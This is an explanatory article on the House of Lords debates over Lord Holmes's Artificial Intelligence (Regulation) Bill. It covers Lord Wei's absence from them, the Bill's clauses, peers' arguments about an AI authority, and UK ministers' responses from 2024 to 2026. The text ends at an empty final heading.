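# Lord Wei and the House of Lords debates on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

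## What the official record shows about Lord Wei and the Bill

Lord Wei did not speak in the House of Lords debate on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 March 2024. The transcript contains no speech by him, and he was not on the list of speakers that Parliament published for the day.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025, and neither version has become law. It would create an AI authority to look across the UK's existing regulators and find the problems with AI that none of them covers. It would also turn the government's voluntary principles for AI into law and put some duties on companies, such as labelling products that use AI.

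The Bill is a private member's bill, which any member of either House who is not a minister can introduce. Few such bills pass without government support, because ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons. Peers often use them to make an argument and get a minister to answer it, mainly at second reading, when a House debates the general idea of a bill and leaves the wording for later. The Bill had its second reading in the Lords on 22 March 2024, so a peer with a view on whether the UK needs an AI law would most naturally have given it then.

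Hansard is the official report of what members say in Parliament, and it also records votes. Its editors tidy slips and repetitions but otherwise keep close to the spoken words. It does not cover private meetings, letters to ministers, or the attendance of members who only listen to a debate.

Lord Wei (Nathanael Ming-Yan Wei, usually called Nat) has been a Conservative life peer since 28 May 2010, when he was 33. Life peers are appointed, and their seats do not pass to their children. Before that he worked at the consultancy McKinsey and joined the founding team of Teach First, a charity that recruits graduates to teach in schools in poorer areas. David Cameron's government appointed him as an unpaid adviser on the Big Society, its programme for handing more public work to volunteers and community groups. He announced in May 2011 that he was leaving the role. He has since advised technology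 start-ups and venture capital firms, including Future Planet Capital.

Lord Wei might well have taken part, given that background and his seat on the Lords Science and Technology Committee at the time. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Wei*, a profile on a website that republishes and indexes Hansard, lists him as a committee member from 12 May 2022 to 30 January 2025. Some outdated online biographies still describe him as a member of the committee. He remains a member of the House of Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Wei*.

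### Who spoke on 22 March 2024

Peers who want to speak at a second reading put their names down in advance, and the government whips' office publishes the list. UK Parliament gives 21 names for this debate, and Lord Wei's is not among them.

The list alone does not show who spoke, since peers can drop out and others can step in, and both happened here. Baroness Anelay of St Johns, a Conservative, had put her name down but did not speak. Lord Leong, who was due to speak from the Labour front bench, could not attend. Baroness Twycross took his place and told the House that she would use much of what he had prepared. Removing the two absent speakers from the list and adding Baroness Twycross gives 20 speakers.

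The transcript bears this out, though it takes two copies to see it. A plain-text copy of the official Hansard report runs from one speech to the next without any names, and most of the speeches open with the same "My Lords". The names come from Hansard's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024), a version on Parallel Parliament with the speaker's name and party above each speech. These are the 20, with the party labels of that version:

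| Group | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Conservative (9) | Lord Holmes of Richmond, Lord Young of Cookham, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, Lord Vaizey of Didcot, Baroness Moyo, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate, Lord Ranger of Northwood, Viscount Camrose (the minister) |
| Crossbench, meaning independent of any party (5) | Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, Baroness Kidron, Lord Freyberg, the Earl of Erroll, Baroness Finlay of Llandaff |
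| Labour (3) | Viscount Chandos, Lord Davies of Brixton, Baroness Twycross |
| Liberal Democrat (1) | Lord Clement-Jones |
| Ulster Unionist (1) | Lord Empey |
| Bishops (1) | The Bishop of Worcester |

A peer who is not on the list can still appear in Hansard by interrupting someone else's speech with a question, but nobody did so in this debate. The debate began at 10:06, and the House had moved on to another bill by 12:29. Hansard records only the 20 speeches and Lord Holmes's short closing reply between those times.

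The two copies differ in wording. In the labelled one, Lord Davies of Brixton agrees with a colleague that regulation "is necessarily the enemy of economic success". In the official text he says it "is not necessarily the enemy", which must be right, since he had just welcomed the Bill and called for a regulator. Hansard's editors most likely corrected the line after Parallel Parliament copied it. The error is no reason to doubt the names, but the official text is the better source for quotations.

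The House gave the Bill its second reading without a division (a formal vote in which members go on record for or against), so neither Lord Wei nor any other peer has a recorded vote at this stage.

### The Bill's other stages

The Bill had its first reading, a formality without debate, on 22 November 2023. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024) records that Lord Holmes declared his technology interests and introduced the Bill, which the House then ordered to be printed.

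After second reading, the Bill was due to go to a Committee of the Whole House, where any peer can propose changes to the wording, but the committee never met. On 24 April 2024 Lord Holmes asked the House to drop the stage because, he said, nobody had put down an amendment or indicated a wish to speak in committee. His motion is recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) under "Order of Commitment discharged". Holmes published the same words on his website, with a note that the House agreed.

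Lord Wei tabled no amendment, which is a little more informative about him than his absence in March. A peer can miss a debate because of a diary clash, but Lord Wei had a month to table an amendment, whether he wanted to strengthen the Bill or gut it. No other peer tabled one either, including those who had praised the Bill and those who had told Lord Holmes they could not support it.

The Bill had its third reading, the last stage in the Lords, on 10 May 2024. According to Hansard, four people spoke: Lord Holmes, Lord Leong for Labour, Viscount Camrose for the government, and Lord Empey, who asked a question at the end. Viscount Camrose said the government did not support the Bill. The House passed it anyway, again without a division, and sent it to the Commons.

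Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, a tracker page for the Bill, shows no Commons stage. The Bill had been awaiting Commons consideration for less than three weeks when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, after Rishi Sunak called a general election for July. Dissolution ends every bill that has not finished its passage.

Lord Holmes, by then in opposition to a Labour government, reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. The only stage listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) is that first reading, so the second version had no debate in which Lord Wei could have spoken. It lapsed when the 2024–26 session of Parliament ended, as private members' bills that start in the Lords do if they have not passed by then. It is uncertain whether Lord Holmes has introduced it a third time.

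### What Lord Wei has said about AI elsewhere

There is not much, and the nearest thing to it comes from a bill about schools.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill is a government bill that would, among other things, make local authorities keep registers of children who are not in school. Lord Wei, who has described driving his own children long distances to exam centres, spoke on it repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 on behalf of families who educate at home. Much of what he said concerned data. Hansard's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) contains two speeches that come close to discussing AI without using the term.

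On 18 September 2025 Lord Wei spoke to his Amendment 502YQ, which would have let public bodies collect or keep a child's personal data only where this was strictly necessary to protect the child from significant harm. He called the amendment mainly a way to probe what the government meant to do with the information. He took the harm threshold from section 31 of the Children Act 1989, which the courts already use to decide when the state may intervene in family life. Another part of the amendment dealt with profiling, and he argued that the state should not build long-term behavioural profiles of children or monitor families against vague measures of compliance.

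Other peers had spent that debate on the companies that sell technology to schools, but Lord Wei said he wanted to turn to the government's own collection of data. The next speaker, Lord Storey, did talk about AI. He described an intern who had handed him an impressive speech that turned out to be machine-written.

Lord Wei went further in his second speech, on 28 January 2026. His Amendment 148A would have let a local authority share information from the register only where this was necessary and proportionate for the education or welfare of the individual child. It would have ruled out using the information for "population-level profiling, predictive modelling, automated risk scoring or speculative secondary uses". An official could still have shared a child's record out of concern for that child, but the authority could not have run the whole register through software that ranks families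 by how likely they are to be a problem.

Three companion amendments dealt with what happens to the records:

- Amendment 148B would have required ministers to consult the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, and representatives of affected families before making rules for the register.
- Amendment 148D would have had authorities delete an entry after five years, or sooner if the child no longer belonged on the register, unless they had recorded safeguarding grounds for keeping it.
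- Amendment 161D would have given families written reasons for decisions and a right to correct factual errors.

Lord Crisp, a crossbencher, said he had a lot of sympathy with Lord Wei's amendments on data security. He pointed out that there would be about 150 separate registers, each of which could go wrong.

Risk scoring of this kind is a common use of machine learning in public services, although a simple formula that is not AI can also produce a score. Lord Wei has therefore, in effect, asked Parliament to ban one kind of automated judgement about families. But his concern was how the state uses data about children, and he did not discuss AI developers, an AI regulator or Lord Holmes's Bill.

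An older contribution is more directly about AI. According to biographical accounts, which cite the Lords debate on House of Lords governance of 8 December 2021, Lord Wei has promoted AI-assisted "swarm" tools that combine many people's judgements into one forecast or decision. This is an interest in using AI to make better decisions, and it has no obvious bearing on how the law should control the technology.

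*Speeches*, on Lord Wei's own website, lists his contributions across at least four pages. The page covering October 2013 to May 2018 lists ten, on subjects such as China, ageing, Brexit and the National Citizen Service. None of the ten titles mentions AI. The closest is a September 2015 speech on the civilian use of drones. The page ends more than five years before Lord Holmes introduced the Bill, so it does not show what Lord Wei said later.

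Lord Wei's Parallel Parliament profile for the Parliament elected in 2024, in a version from October 2025, gives little sign of an interest in AI. It counts 19 contributions to debates under the Department for Education, nine under Work and Pensions and one under the Treasury. It does not list the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI. If the three listed departments are his most frequent, he made at most one contribution to debates under any other department. The profile also records no written questions and no bills introduced by him in that Parliament. It is not wholly reliable, however, because it shows no spoken contributions to debates on legislation, although he spoke at length on the schools bill that September.

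The debate of 22 March 2024 also predates the Lords debates on advanced AI in 2026. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, the day after Lord Wei's speech on risk scoring, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at most intellectual tasks (Hansard, 2026). Peers returned to superintelligence on 3 February (Hansard, 2026), and on 4 June they held a short debate on the case for an AI bill covering every sector. Lord Wei's absence on 22 March 2024 is no evidence of whether he spoke in any of these debates, but the names of the speakers in each can be checked, as above.

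A quick search of Hansard for Lord Wei can easily turn up Lord Weir of Ballyholme, a different peer. On 5 June 2026 Lord Weir introduced a bill on the sovereignty of the Chagos Islands, and the House then debated AI and human relationships. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the two items next to each other.

### What his silence can and cannot show

Twenty of the close to 800 members of the Lords in March 2024 spoke in the debate. The House tends to take private members' bills on Fridays, when many members are away, and it took this one on a Friday.

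Lord Leong's case shows how little can be inferred from a peer's silence. He also said nothing on 22 March, and if the Bill had died that afternoon, Hansard would have recorded nothing from him about it. But he had held a view all along. Seven weeks later he explained that he had been unable to speak at second reading and told the House that Labour supported the principles behind the Bill. Baroness Anelay cared enough to put her name down to speak, but the debate does not show which side she would have taken.

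Lord Wei's view of the Bill cannot be inferred from his party's, because the Conservatives who spoke disagreed about its central proposal, a new AI authority. Lord Holmes wanted the authority, Lord Fairfax wanted a dedicated and well-funded regulator, Baroness Stowell could not back the Bill because of the authority, and Viscount Camrose had reservations on behalf of the Conservative government of the time. Parallel Parliament lists Lord Wei as voting in 66 divisions in the present Parliament, up to October 2025, and never against the majority of his party, but there was no division on this Bill.

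Lord Wei's speeches on the schools bill could be used to argue that he would support or oppose the AI Bill, but either conclusion would be a guess. On 18 September 2025 he attacked excessive bureaucracy as a means of control. He proposed that the government review every measure in the schools bill each year, and that a failing measure lapse within two years if ministers did nothing about it. The government replied that it would act if its ordinary review found problems, and that automatic repeal would not necessarily be proportionate. Given these views, he might well dislike the idea of a new AI authority. But he also wanted a statutory ban on automated risk scoring, along with written reasons and a right to correct mistakes. Those demands are consistent with Lord Holmes's complaint that people often have nowhere to go when an AI system makes a bad decision about them.

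On 10 September 2025, in Hansard's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Wei spoke for an amendment by Lord Holmes that would have required a code of practice on school attendance, and called it "a modest proposal". Anyone searching for the two names together will quickly find this speech, but it is about fines and attendance orders for parents and does not mention the AI Bill.

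ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, publishes the names of UK politicians who support its statement. Lord Wei was not among them in May 2026. His absence from the list is weak evidence about his views, since a peer may agree with the campaign without signing or may never have heard from it.

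## What peers argued about an AI authority, innovation and risk

Other peers, not Lord Wei, made the arguments below. Several supporters and opponents of the Bill thought it was stronger than its text makes it.

### What the Bill would do

The version that Lord Holmes introduced in November 2023, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, is five pages long. Its ninth and last clause deals only with the title, the start date and the places where the law would apply. The other eight are these:

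| Clause | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 1. AI authority | Makes a minister set up the authority. Its eleven functions include checking that regulators take account of AI, finding gaps between them, reviewing existing law and monitoring risks across the economy. |
| 2. Principles | Lists principles to which the authority must "have regard". Five come from the government's 2023 White Paper: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. |
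| 3. Sandboxes | Has the authority work with regulators on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products on real customers, on a small scale and under supervision. |
| 4. AI responsible officers | Requires any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an officer to ensure that its use is safe, ethical and unbiased. |
| 5. Labelling and intellectual property | Makes anyone who trains AI give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property used, and an assurance of consent. Suppliers must give customers warnings and labels, and businesses must admit accredited auditors. |
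| 6. Public engagement | Has the authority run a long-term programme to involve the public in questions about AI. |
| 7. Definitions | Defines AI broadly, as technology that lets a device or software perceive its surroundings through data, interpret the data in a way meant to approximate thinking, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. Generative AI counts. |
| 8. Offences and fines | Lets ministers create offences, fees and fines through later regulations. |

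Very little of this would take effect without further regulations, which clauses 1, 4 and 5 require a minister to write. The Bill itself creates no offence. Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023), a legal commentary, called it simply a framework for producing regulations.

Clause 2 is also weaker than it sounds. Lord Holmes told the House that it would put the White Paper's principles on a statutory footing. It would, but a duty to "have regard" to the principles only requires the authority to consider them. The clause places no duty on companies, so a company that ignored fairness would not breach it.

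The March 2025 version again includes an authority, accredited auditors and AI officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority*.

### Whether the UK needs an AI authority

Lord Holmes expected peers to fear a huge new bureaucracy, and he said in his opening speech that he did not want one. He said the authority would in many ways not be much bigger in scope than the unit the government was already planning. He later called it a small "r" regulator in Computer Weekly.

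Among the bill's supporters, Lord Fairfax wanted a single, dedicated AI regulator immediately. Lord Empey argued that people with the right expertise are scarce, and that a regulator with too much else on its agenda would produce something "dilute and feeble". The Bishop of Worcester thought the big technology companies' record ruled out a voluntary system, and wanted legal powers, financial penalties and an authority funded by industry, on the model of the Online Safety Act.

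Clause 8 would let ministers introduce fees and fines, so they could have done much of what the bishop wanted through regulations. They could not have created Lord Fairfax's regulator this way, because it would need powers to investigate companies and give them orders, and Clause 1 includes neither.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, supported the Bill for almost the opposite reason. He argued that innovators dread regulation because Parliament has made it so complicated, and that nobody would come to the UK if it built another body like the financial regulator. He wanted simple principles and an independent regulator outside any ministry. He also saw room for self-regulation backed by the courts, which he credited with much of the country's development in the 19th century.

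He said the fundamental flaw of government policy was that it left the current regulators in place. The Bill also leaves them in place, since nearly everything in Clause 1 works through them. It doesn't secure the independence he wanted either, because a minister could rewrite the authority's functions or dissolve it after consulting anyone the minister thought appropriate, subject to a vote in each House.

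Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, rejected the idea of an AI authority and preferred to equip existing regulators to hold technology companies to account in their own sectors. Baroness Kidron had considered that route but thought it would take an enormous legislative effort, and noted that the bills then before Parliament on data, media and digital markets did not address AI. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, added that the government expected existing regulators to coordinate with each other but had given them no new powers and named no lead regulator. Kidron and Clement-Jones gave good reasons for somebody to coordinate the regulators, but they didn't show that this requires a new statutory body, because a team of civil servants could do it too.

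Lord Ranger did not believe that any single authority could manage the technology. He went through the list of functions and concluded that the body would need vast resources. Lord Holmes's description of a small body is a fair answer on Clause 1, because most of those functions are reviewing, monitoring and advising. But Clause 5 would require everyone who trains an AI system to send the authority a record of all the third-party data they used. Somebody would have to read those records, and the Bill contains no provision for a budget.

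Lord Vaizey did not think this was the time for an AI safety regulator, and he pointed out that the internet's technical standards had long relied on self-regulation. He did not oppose regulators in general. He had strongly supported the Online Safety Act, which he valued for the staff and expertise that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had gained. He also complained that so many bodies now worked on AI that it was hard to tell which was responsible for what.

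That complaint is close to a request for the "gap analysis" in Clause 1(2)(c), which Lord Young of Cookham said should survive even if the rest of the Bill fell. He had searched the White Paper and the government's later response for a list of regulators and what each of them regulates, but had not found one. He gave the example of schools, where the Department for Education, the schools inspectorate, the exams regulator and the universities regulator all have a share of education, and it is unclear which of them checks the AI that marks homework. Holmes recounts in *AI Bill regulatory capability* that Lord Young later asked the government for the list and did not get it.

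Lord Young's argument is probably the best one for the Bill in the debate, because peers can accept it whatever they think about how dangerous AI is. It is a weaker argument for creating an authority, since a minister could order a gap analysis without passing a law.

Lord Davies of Brixton noticed that Lord Holmes's Bill never defines the "relevant regulators" on which Clause 1 depends. Lord Holmes admitted that the word "relevant" was doing "some quite heavy lifting" and said he meant all the economic regulators, plus any other whose sector develops or uses AI, which by 2024 included most regulators.

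### Whether regulation would hold back innovation

Baroness Moyo, an economist, supported the Bill but feared that caution would become the "cultural bedrock" of the authority it would create. She found much more in the text about risk than about innovation. She cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add $4.4 trillion a year to profits, nearly one and a half times the UK's GDP.

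The bill's text partly supports her view. Lord Holmes said that the authority must have a pro-innovation purpose, but no clause gives it one. The authority would have to support sandboxes, check how far the rules help innovation, and consider whether each burden was proportionate, including the effect on UK competitiveness.

That proportionality test applies only to the authority, while a minister would write the rules on AI officers. Lord Holmes told peers that a start-up would not need to devote a whole person to the role. But Clause 4 covers "any business" that uses AI, without exemptions, so a self-employed plumber who drafts invoices with a chatbot would have to designate an officer.

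Baroness Stowell was more concerned about who gains from rules. She argued that extensive rules can entrench the companies that already dominate a market, and that safety testing must not become a barrier to newcomers. She also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Her committee had described that risk as "real and growing" the month before, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

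Lord Fairfax also cited capture, but to argue for a regulator. He said that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had warned that AI might threaten humanity with extinction and then declined to legislate, and that some people suspected the companies had captured him. The risk of capture therefore does little to settle whether the UK should have an AI authority, since companies can also pressure ministers and existing regulators. Baroness Stowell seems to have recognised this. Computer Weekly reported that, after the government replied to her committee's report, she wrote back to criticise it for doing too little about capture in key public bodies. The UK had no AI authority at the time.

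Labour's Viscount Chandos answered the general fear of regulation by arguing that regulation is necessary for economic success. He cited evidence given to a Lords committee by a representative of the drug company Merck, who said that the life sciences industry thrives in countries with strong regulation. The example is weaker support than it seems, because Merck can easily afford compliance costs and, if Baroness Stowell's argument is right, would be comfortable with strict rules.

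Lord Clement-Jones made a better case, arguing that companies need clarity and consistency before they invest and that people will not trust AI unless somebody controls its risks. He wanted international standards for testing and audit, so that a British developer could sell abroad even where the law differed. Lord Holmes pointed to the sandbox that the UK created for financial technology in 2016, which well over 50 jurisdictions have since copied. The sandbox is good evidence that a regulator can help new firms, though the UK set it up without an AI authority.

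Peers divided differently on copyright. Baroness Stowell, who opposed the Bill, wanted the government to update the law because technology firms were using creative work without permission or payment. Lord Freyberg cited a survey of 1,000 artists and their representatives in which 74% were concerned about companies using their work to train AI. He welcomed Clause 5 but said artists would have liked a specific clause on payment. He might have pressed harder on consent, because Clause 5 allows regulations to treat it as implied unless the owner opts out. That is much less than the "consented, negotiated, paid-for" arrangement that Lord Holmes said creators wanted.

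### Which risks the law should address

Lord Fairfax gave the debate's starkest warning. He quoted a statement that Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had issued after meeting in Beijing the previous week. The scientists said that unsafe AI might pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", and called on countries to register AI models and training runs (the computing jobs that produce a model) above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

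Baroness Stowell thought that "existential sci-fi scenarios" had led to too narrow a view of safety. She wanted the government to act quickly on cyberattacks, synthetic child sexual abuse material, bias and discrimination. She also asked for proper safety tests for the riskiest models. Although she and Lord Fairfax described the risks in different terms, both wanted special treatment for a small number of powerful systems.

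The Earl of Erroll doubted that the law could control how AI works. He said nobody can be sure what a system has learned, and some systems can modify their own code, so Parliament should legislate about outcomes. The common law had done this with killing and theft, he argued, and the same approach could settle who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. This works well for harms that happen one at a time and leave somebody to sue, but it does little about the risk of extinction that worried Lord Fairfax, because no court could remedy it afterwards.

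Baroness Twycross, speaking for the Labour front bench, said self-regulation was not enough and that a Labour government would require safety reports from companies developing frontier AI (the most advanced models). She welcomed the principles behind Lord Holmes's Bill but was open-minded about the solution.

The Bill has no such requirement. A developer of the most powerful models would have to appoint an AI officer, give the authority a record of its training data, assure the authority that it had consent to use the data, and let accredited auditors examine its "processes and systems". Those audits might cover dangerous capabilities if the regulations were demanding enough. But the Bill does not require licences, set a threshold of computing power, make models pass a test before release or create a power to stop a training run. It also does not address models that companies train abroad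 and sell in the UK.

The training-data record comes closest to the registration that Lord Fairfax wanted, since the authority would at least learn from it who was training models. But it concerns where the data came from, and it would apply equally to a student's small experiment and the largest model in the world. Lord Fairfax accepted that the Bill might need improving, and it would have needed a new clause to address the risk he cared about most.

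### A job applicant rejected by software

Lord Holmes asked the House where a person should go after an AI tool wrongly leaves them off a job shortlist. He credited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, with identifying this gap in regulation. Its report *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) lists recruitment among the activities that no single regulator oversees.

*Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee jobs and gives eligible applicants an online personality test. Suppose software scores the test and rejects a graduate who falls below the cut-off.

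The graduate would go to the employer first. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that when no person has played a meaningful part in a decision, applicants can ask how the system reached it, contest it and have a person review it. The law has changed since Lord Holmes spoke. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, it used to prohibit most such decisions, with narrow exceptions, but has allowed them with safeguards since 5 February 2026.

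These rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know they apply. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on talks with more than 30 employers, found that many were probably making fully automated decisions without all the safeguards the law requires. Many did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not properly told applicants about them. The employers had volunteered to talk, and the regulator did not study what happened to applicants, so the findings can't show how many people lost a fair chance.

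If the employer does not help, the graduate can complain to the ICO, which can audit an employer or take enforcement action over its use of personal data but cannot award anyone the job. The other main route is a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, which requires a link to a protected characteristic such as sex, race or disability. Holmes (2025), in *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, recalls a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped in 2018 because it marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities. A woman rejected by such a tool might have a claim if she could find out what it had done, but the Act would not cover a man who lost marks for an unusual CV layout.

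So the graduate could seek redress even in 2024, but had no cheap way to do so, and no regulator was responsible for hiring as a whole. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked the law firm AWO to assess a similar case, in which AI manages workers' shifts. AWO thought a regulator was unlikely to prevent the harm and that it was impractical for a worker to enforce their rights through a court or tribunal. A mortgage applicant treated badly by an AI system could at least go to an ombudsman for free.

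Holmes's 2025 report lists three clauses that could help the job seeker. Under Clause 1, the authority would identify recruitment as a gap, but nobody would have a duty to fill it. The authority also could not take up the job seeker's complaint. Clause 2 would have the authority consider redress as a principle. Clause 4 is the most concrete because the employer would need an officer responsible for unbiased use of AI, although the job seeker would have no right to an answer from that officer.

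Clause 5 would give "customers" labels and a chance to refuse consent in advance, but the customer for recruitment software is the employer, not the graduate. The Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended that the government explore an AI ombudsman to support people in the graduate's position. An ombudsman would have answered Lord Holmes's question more directly than anything in his Bill, which does not include one.

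## How ministers answered, from 2024 to 2026

Conservative and Labour ministers have given Lord Holmes much the same answer, that existing regulators can deal with most AI and a general AI law can wait. None of them was replying to Lord Wei. The ministers' reasons have changed much more than the policy has.

### The White Paper and Viscount Camrose's reply

The White Paper that Rishi Sunak's government published in March 2023 left each existing regulator to apply five principles in its own field. For example, the financial regulator might look at fairness in automated lending, while Ofcom looked at safety online. The White Paper placed no new duties on companies and did not legally require regulators to follow the principles. A team of civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), known as the central function, would coordinate the regulators and watch for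 risks that crossed their boundaries.

Viscount Camrose, the minister who replied to the debate on 22 March 2024, said the strength of the government's approach was that regulators could act on AI straight away. Hansard records his answers to most of the Bill's proposals. He said he had "reservations" about the Bill, but on several proposals he was closer to Lord Holmes's position than that word suggests.

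He thought a central team with no basis in statute was the most proportionate alternative to an AI authority "at present", but accepted that there might later be a case for moving it out of central government. Lord Holmes wanted a body not much bigger in scope than that team, so they mostly disagreed about whether it should be set up by an Act of Parliament. Ministers can set up a team more quickly without an Act, but they can also close it without asking Parliament.

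Viscount Camrose, the minister opposing the Bill, also expected that the government would have to put a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles, after a trial period without one. He gave no date. This duty would have been stronger than Clause 2 of the Bill, which puts a similar duty only on the new authority, because regulators can take enforcement action against companies and the authority could not. He also said the government would work with regulators to look for gaps in their powers, which is roughly the gap analysis that Lord Young wanted to save.

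He agreed with Lord Holmes about sandboxes. The government had paid four regulators to pilot a joint advice service for innovators, the AI and digital hub, which was due to open in mid-May.

He rejected the requirement for AI responsible officers as premature, even for companies developing the most capable systems. He said that for most uses of AI, it could quickly become a burden out of proportion to the risk. The objection is fair, because the clause covers any business using AI.

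His case against compulsory labelling was weaker. He said that nobody had yet proved that a labelling technology works at scale, which is a problem if the aim is to label every AI-generated image with a mark that survives copying. But Lord Holmes mainly wanted people to know when a product or service uses AI, and a company can tell them that in a sentence on its website.

Viscount Camrose promised an update on copyright soon. He did not respond to the clause on public engagement, which Lord Holmes had called probably the most important in the Bill.

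The minister also pointed out that the government had written to key regulators asking them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It had announced more than £100 million for regulators' skills and for AI research and innovation, including £10 million for the regulators' own capabilities. That £10 million is modest for a policy that relies on regulators to supervise AI across the whole economy.

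Lord Holmes had asked what ministers would know in 12 months that they didn't know already. Viscount Camrose answered that a law passed too soon could fail to address the risks, impose needless burdens or quickly go out of date. He accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once it better understood the risks from the most capable systems. He named some of what he was waiting for, including the regulators' plans and the findings of talks with experts on binding rules for the most capable models, due later that year. But he gave no test for deciding when the government understood enough, so it could have waited indefinitely.

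### What followed before the election, and Viscount Camrose's later position

Some of this had happened by the Bill's third reading on 10 May 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, Viscount Camrose reports that the regulators had published their plans and that the government had linked to them all from one web page on 1 May. DSIT had also taken steps to set up a team to monitor risks across sectors.

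Lord Empey objected that the UK had aimed to lead the world and was now slipping back while the European Union had "set out its stall". Viscount Camrose did not accept that the government had lost momentum, and mentioned the AI safety summit it was about to co-host with South Korea. He repeated that it was better to understand the risks in each sector before legislating.

The Conservatives lost the July election. They had got the plans out of the regulators but had not introduced the legal duty.

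ControlAI now lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among the more than 100 UK lawmakers who support its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models. He had already said in 2024 that the developers of those models might need binding rules, and he seems to have decided that they now do. His support for the campaign does not show that he now wants an AI authority or an AI officer in every business, and he may still oppose both.

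### Labour's promise and what replaced it

Lord Leong had told the House at third reading that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation". Labour took office in July 2024, and that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included a commitment to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models.

This plan was narrower than Lord Holmes's. It would not have helped a job applicant rejected by an employer's software, but it would have covered the few companies whose systems most worried Lord Fairfax.

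On 29 April 2025, peers questioned the government about a broader law (indexed in Parallel Parliament's *AI*), and they did so again that autumn. On 17 November, a minister told Lord Holmes that the government could not confirm the timing "of any such Bill" but would keep Parliament informed about any consultations held before it (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

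Lord Holmes said that this government's position, like the last one's, was largely "wait and see". The minister replied that the UK already regulated AI according to context, through its existing regulators. When another peer praised this flexible, sector-led model and hoped it would continue, the minister called this an extremely good point. By then Labour was defending much the same system it had criticised in opposition.

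The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not include an AI bill, although Labour had promised two years earlier to put new duties on AI developers. The government instead announced a regulating for growth bill, with powers to create sandboxes across the economy in which companies could try out new technology with existing duties relaxed. A minister later explained that existing laws may need to change, such as those written on the assumption that a vehicle has a person in it. One peer warned that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could permanently set aside a law after a successful trial.

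### The exchange of 4 June 2026

Lord Holmes secured the June debate on a cross-sector AI bill. Westminster Brief reproduces the Hansard text but leaves out the speakers' names, including that of the minister who replied.

She said that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the government believed in regulating most AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, a health regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. In January 2026 the government had written to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. It had sent similar letters in 2024, but those asked about risks as well as opportunities.

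The minister was proudest of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. She said it had tested more than 30, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. The minister who spoke in November 2025 had also said "more than 30", so the figure is a poor guide to the institute's recent work. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that the institute had recently tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, and that no other government body outside the US had received access to it. He also warned that a future government could close the institute overnight because it has no basis in statute.

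Baroness Alexander, from the minister's own side, asked when the government would consult on AI regulation and whether it would require developers to test high-risk systems before release. The minister gave no date and did not address compulsory testing.

A Conservative peer asked why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate. The minister repeated that regulators understand their own sectors, including the risks to consumers and the state of competition. This is a reasonable argument against a single AI regulator, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 2024 promise, which was about the companies that build the most powerful models. A financial regulator may know banks well but be unable to tell whether a new model could help someone attack the power grid.

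The Conservative peer had made this easier for her by describing the original promise as a commitment to a cross-sector approach. A Labour peer had been more accurate earlier in the debate, when he asked why ministers had replaced binding rules for developers with weaker regulation at the point of use.

Lord Holmes then asked what happens in "a domain with no competent regulator", and how people could expect consistent treatment when they encounter AI in health, education, tax and benefits. The minister answered only the second question. She said consistency is not always the most important principle, because regulators have different aims, such as protecting consumers or cutting carbon emissions.

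His first question is the harder one for the government to answer, because regulation at the point of use requires a regulator, and no single body regulates recruitment. The minister also mentioned the new sandbox powers, but these help companies that existing rules hold back and don't address the lack of oversight that affects job applicants.

### Answers under Andy Burnham

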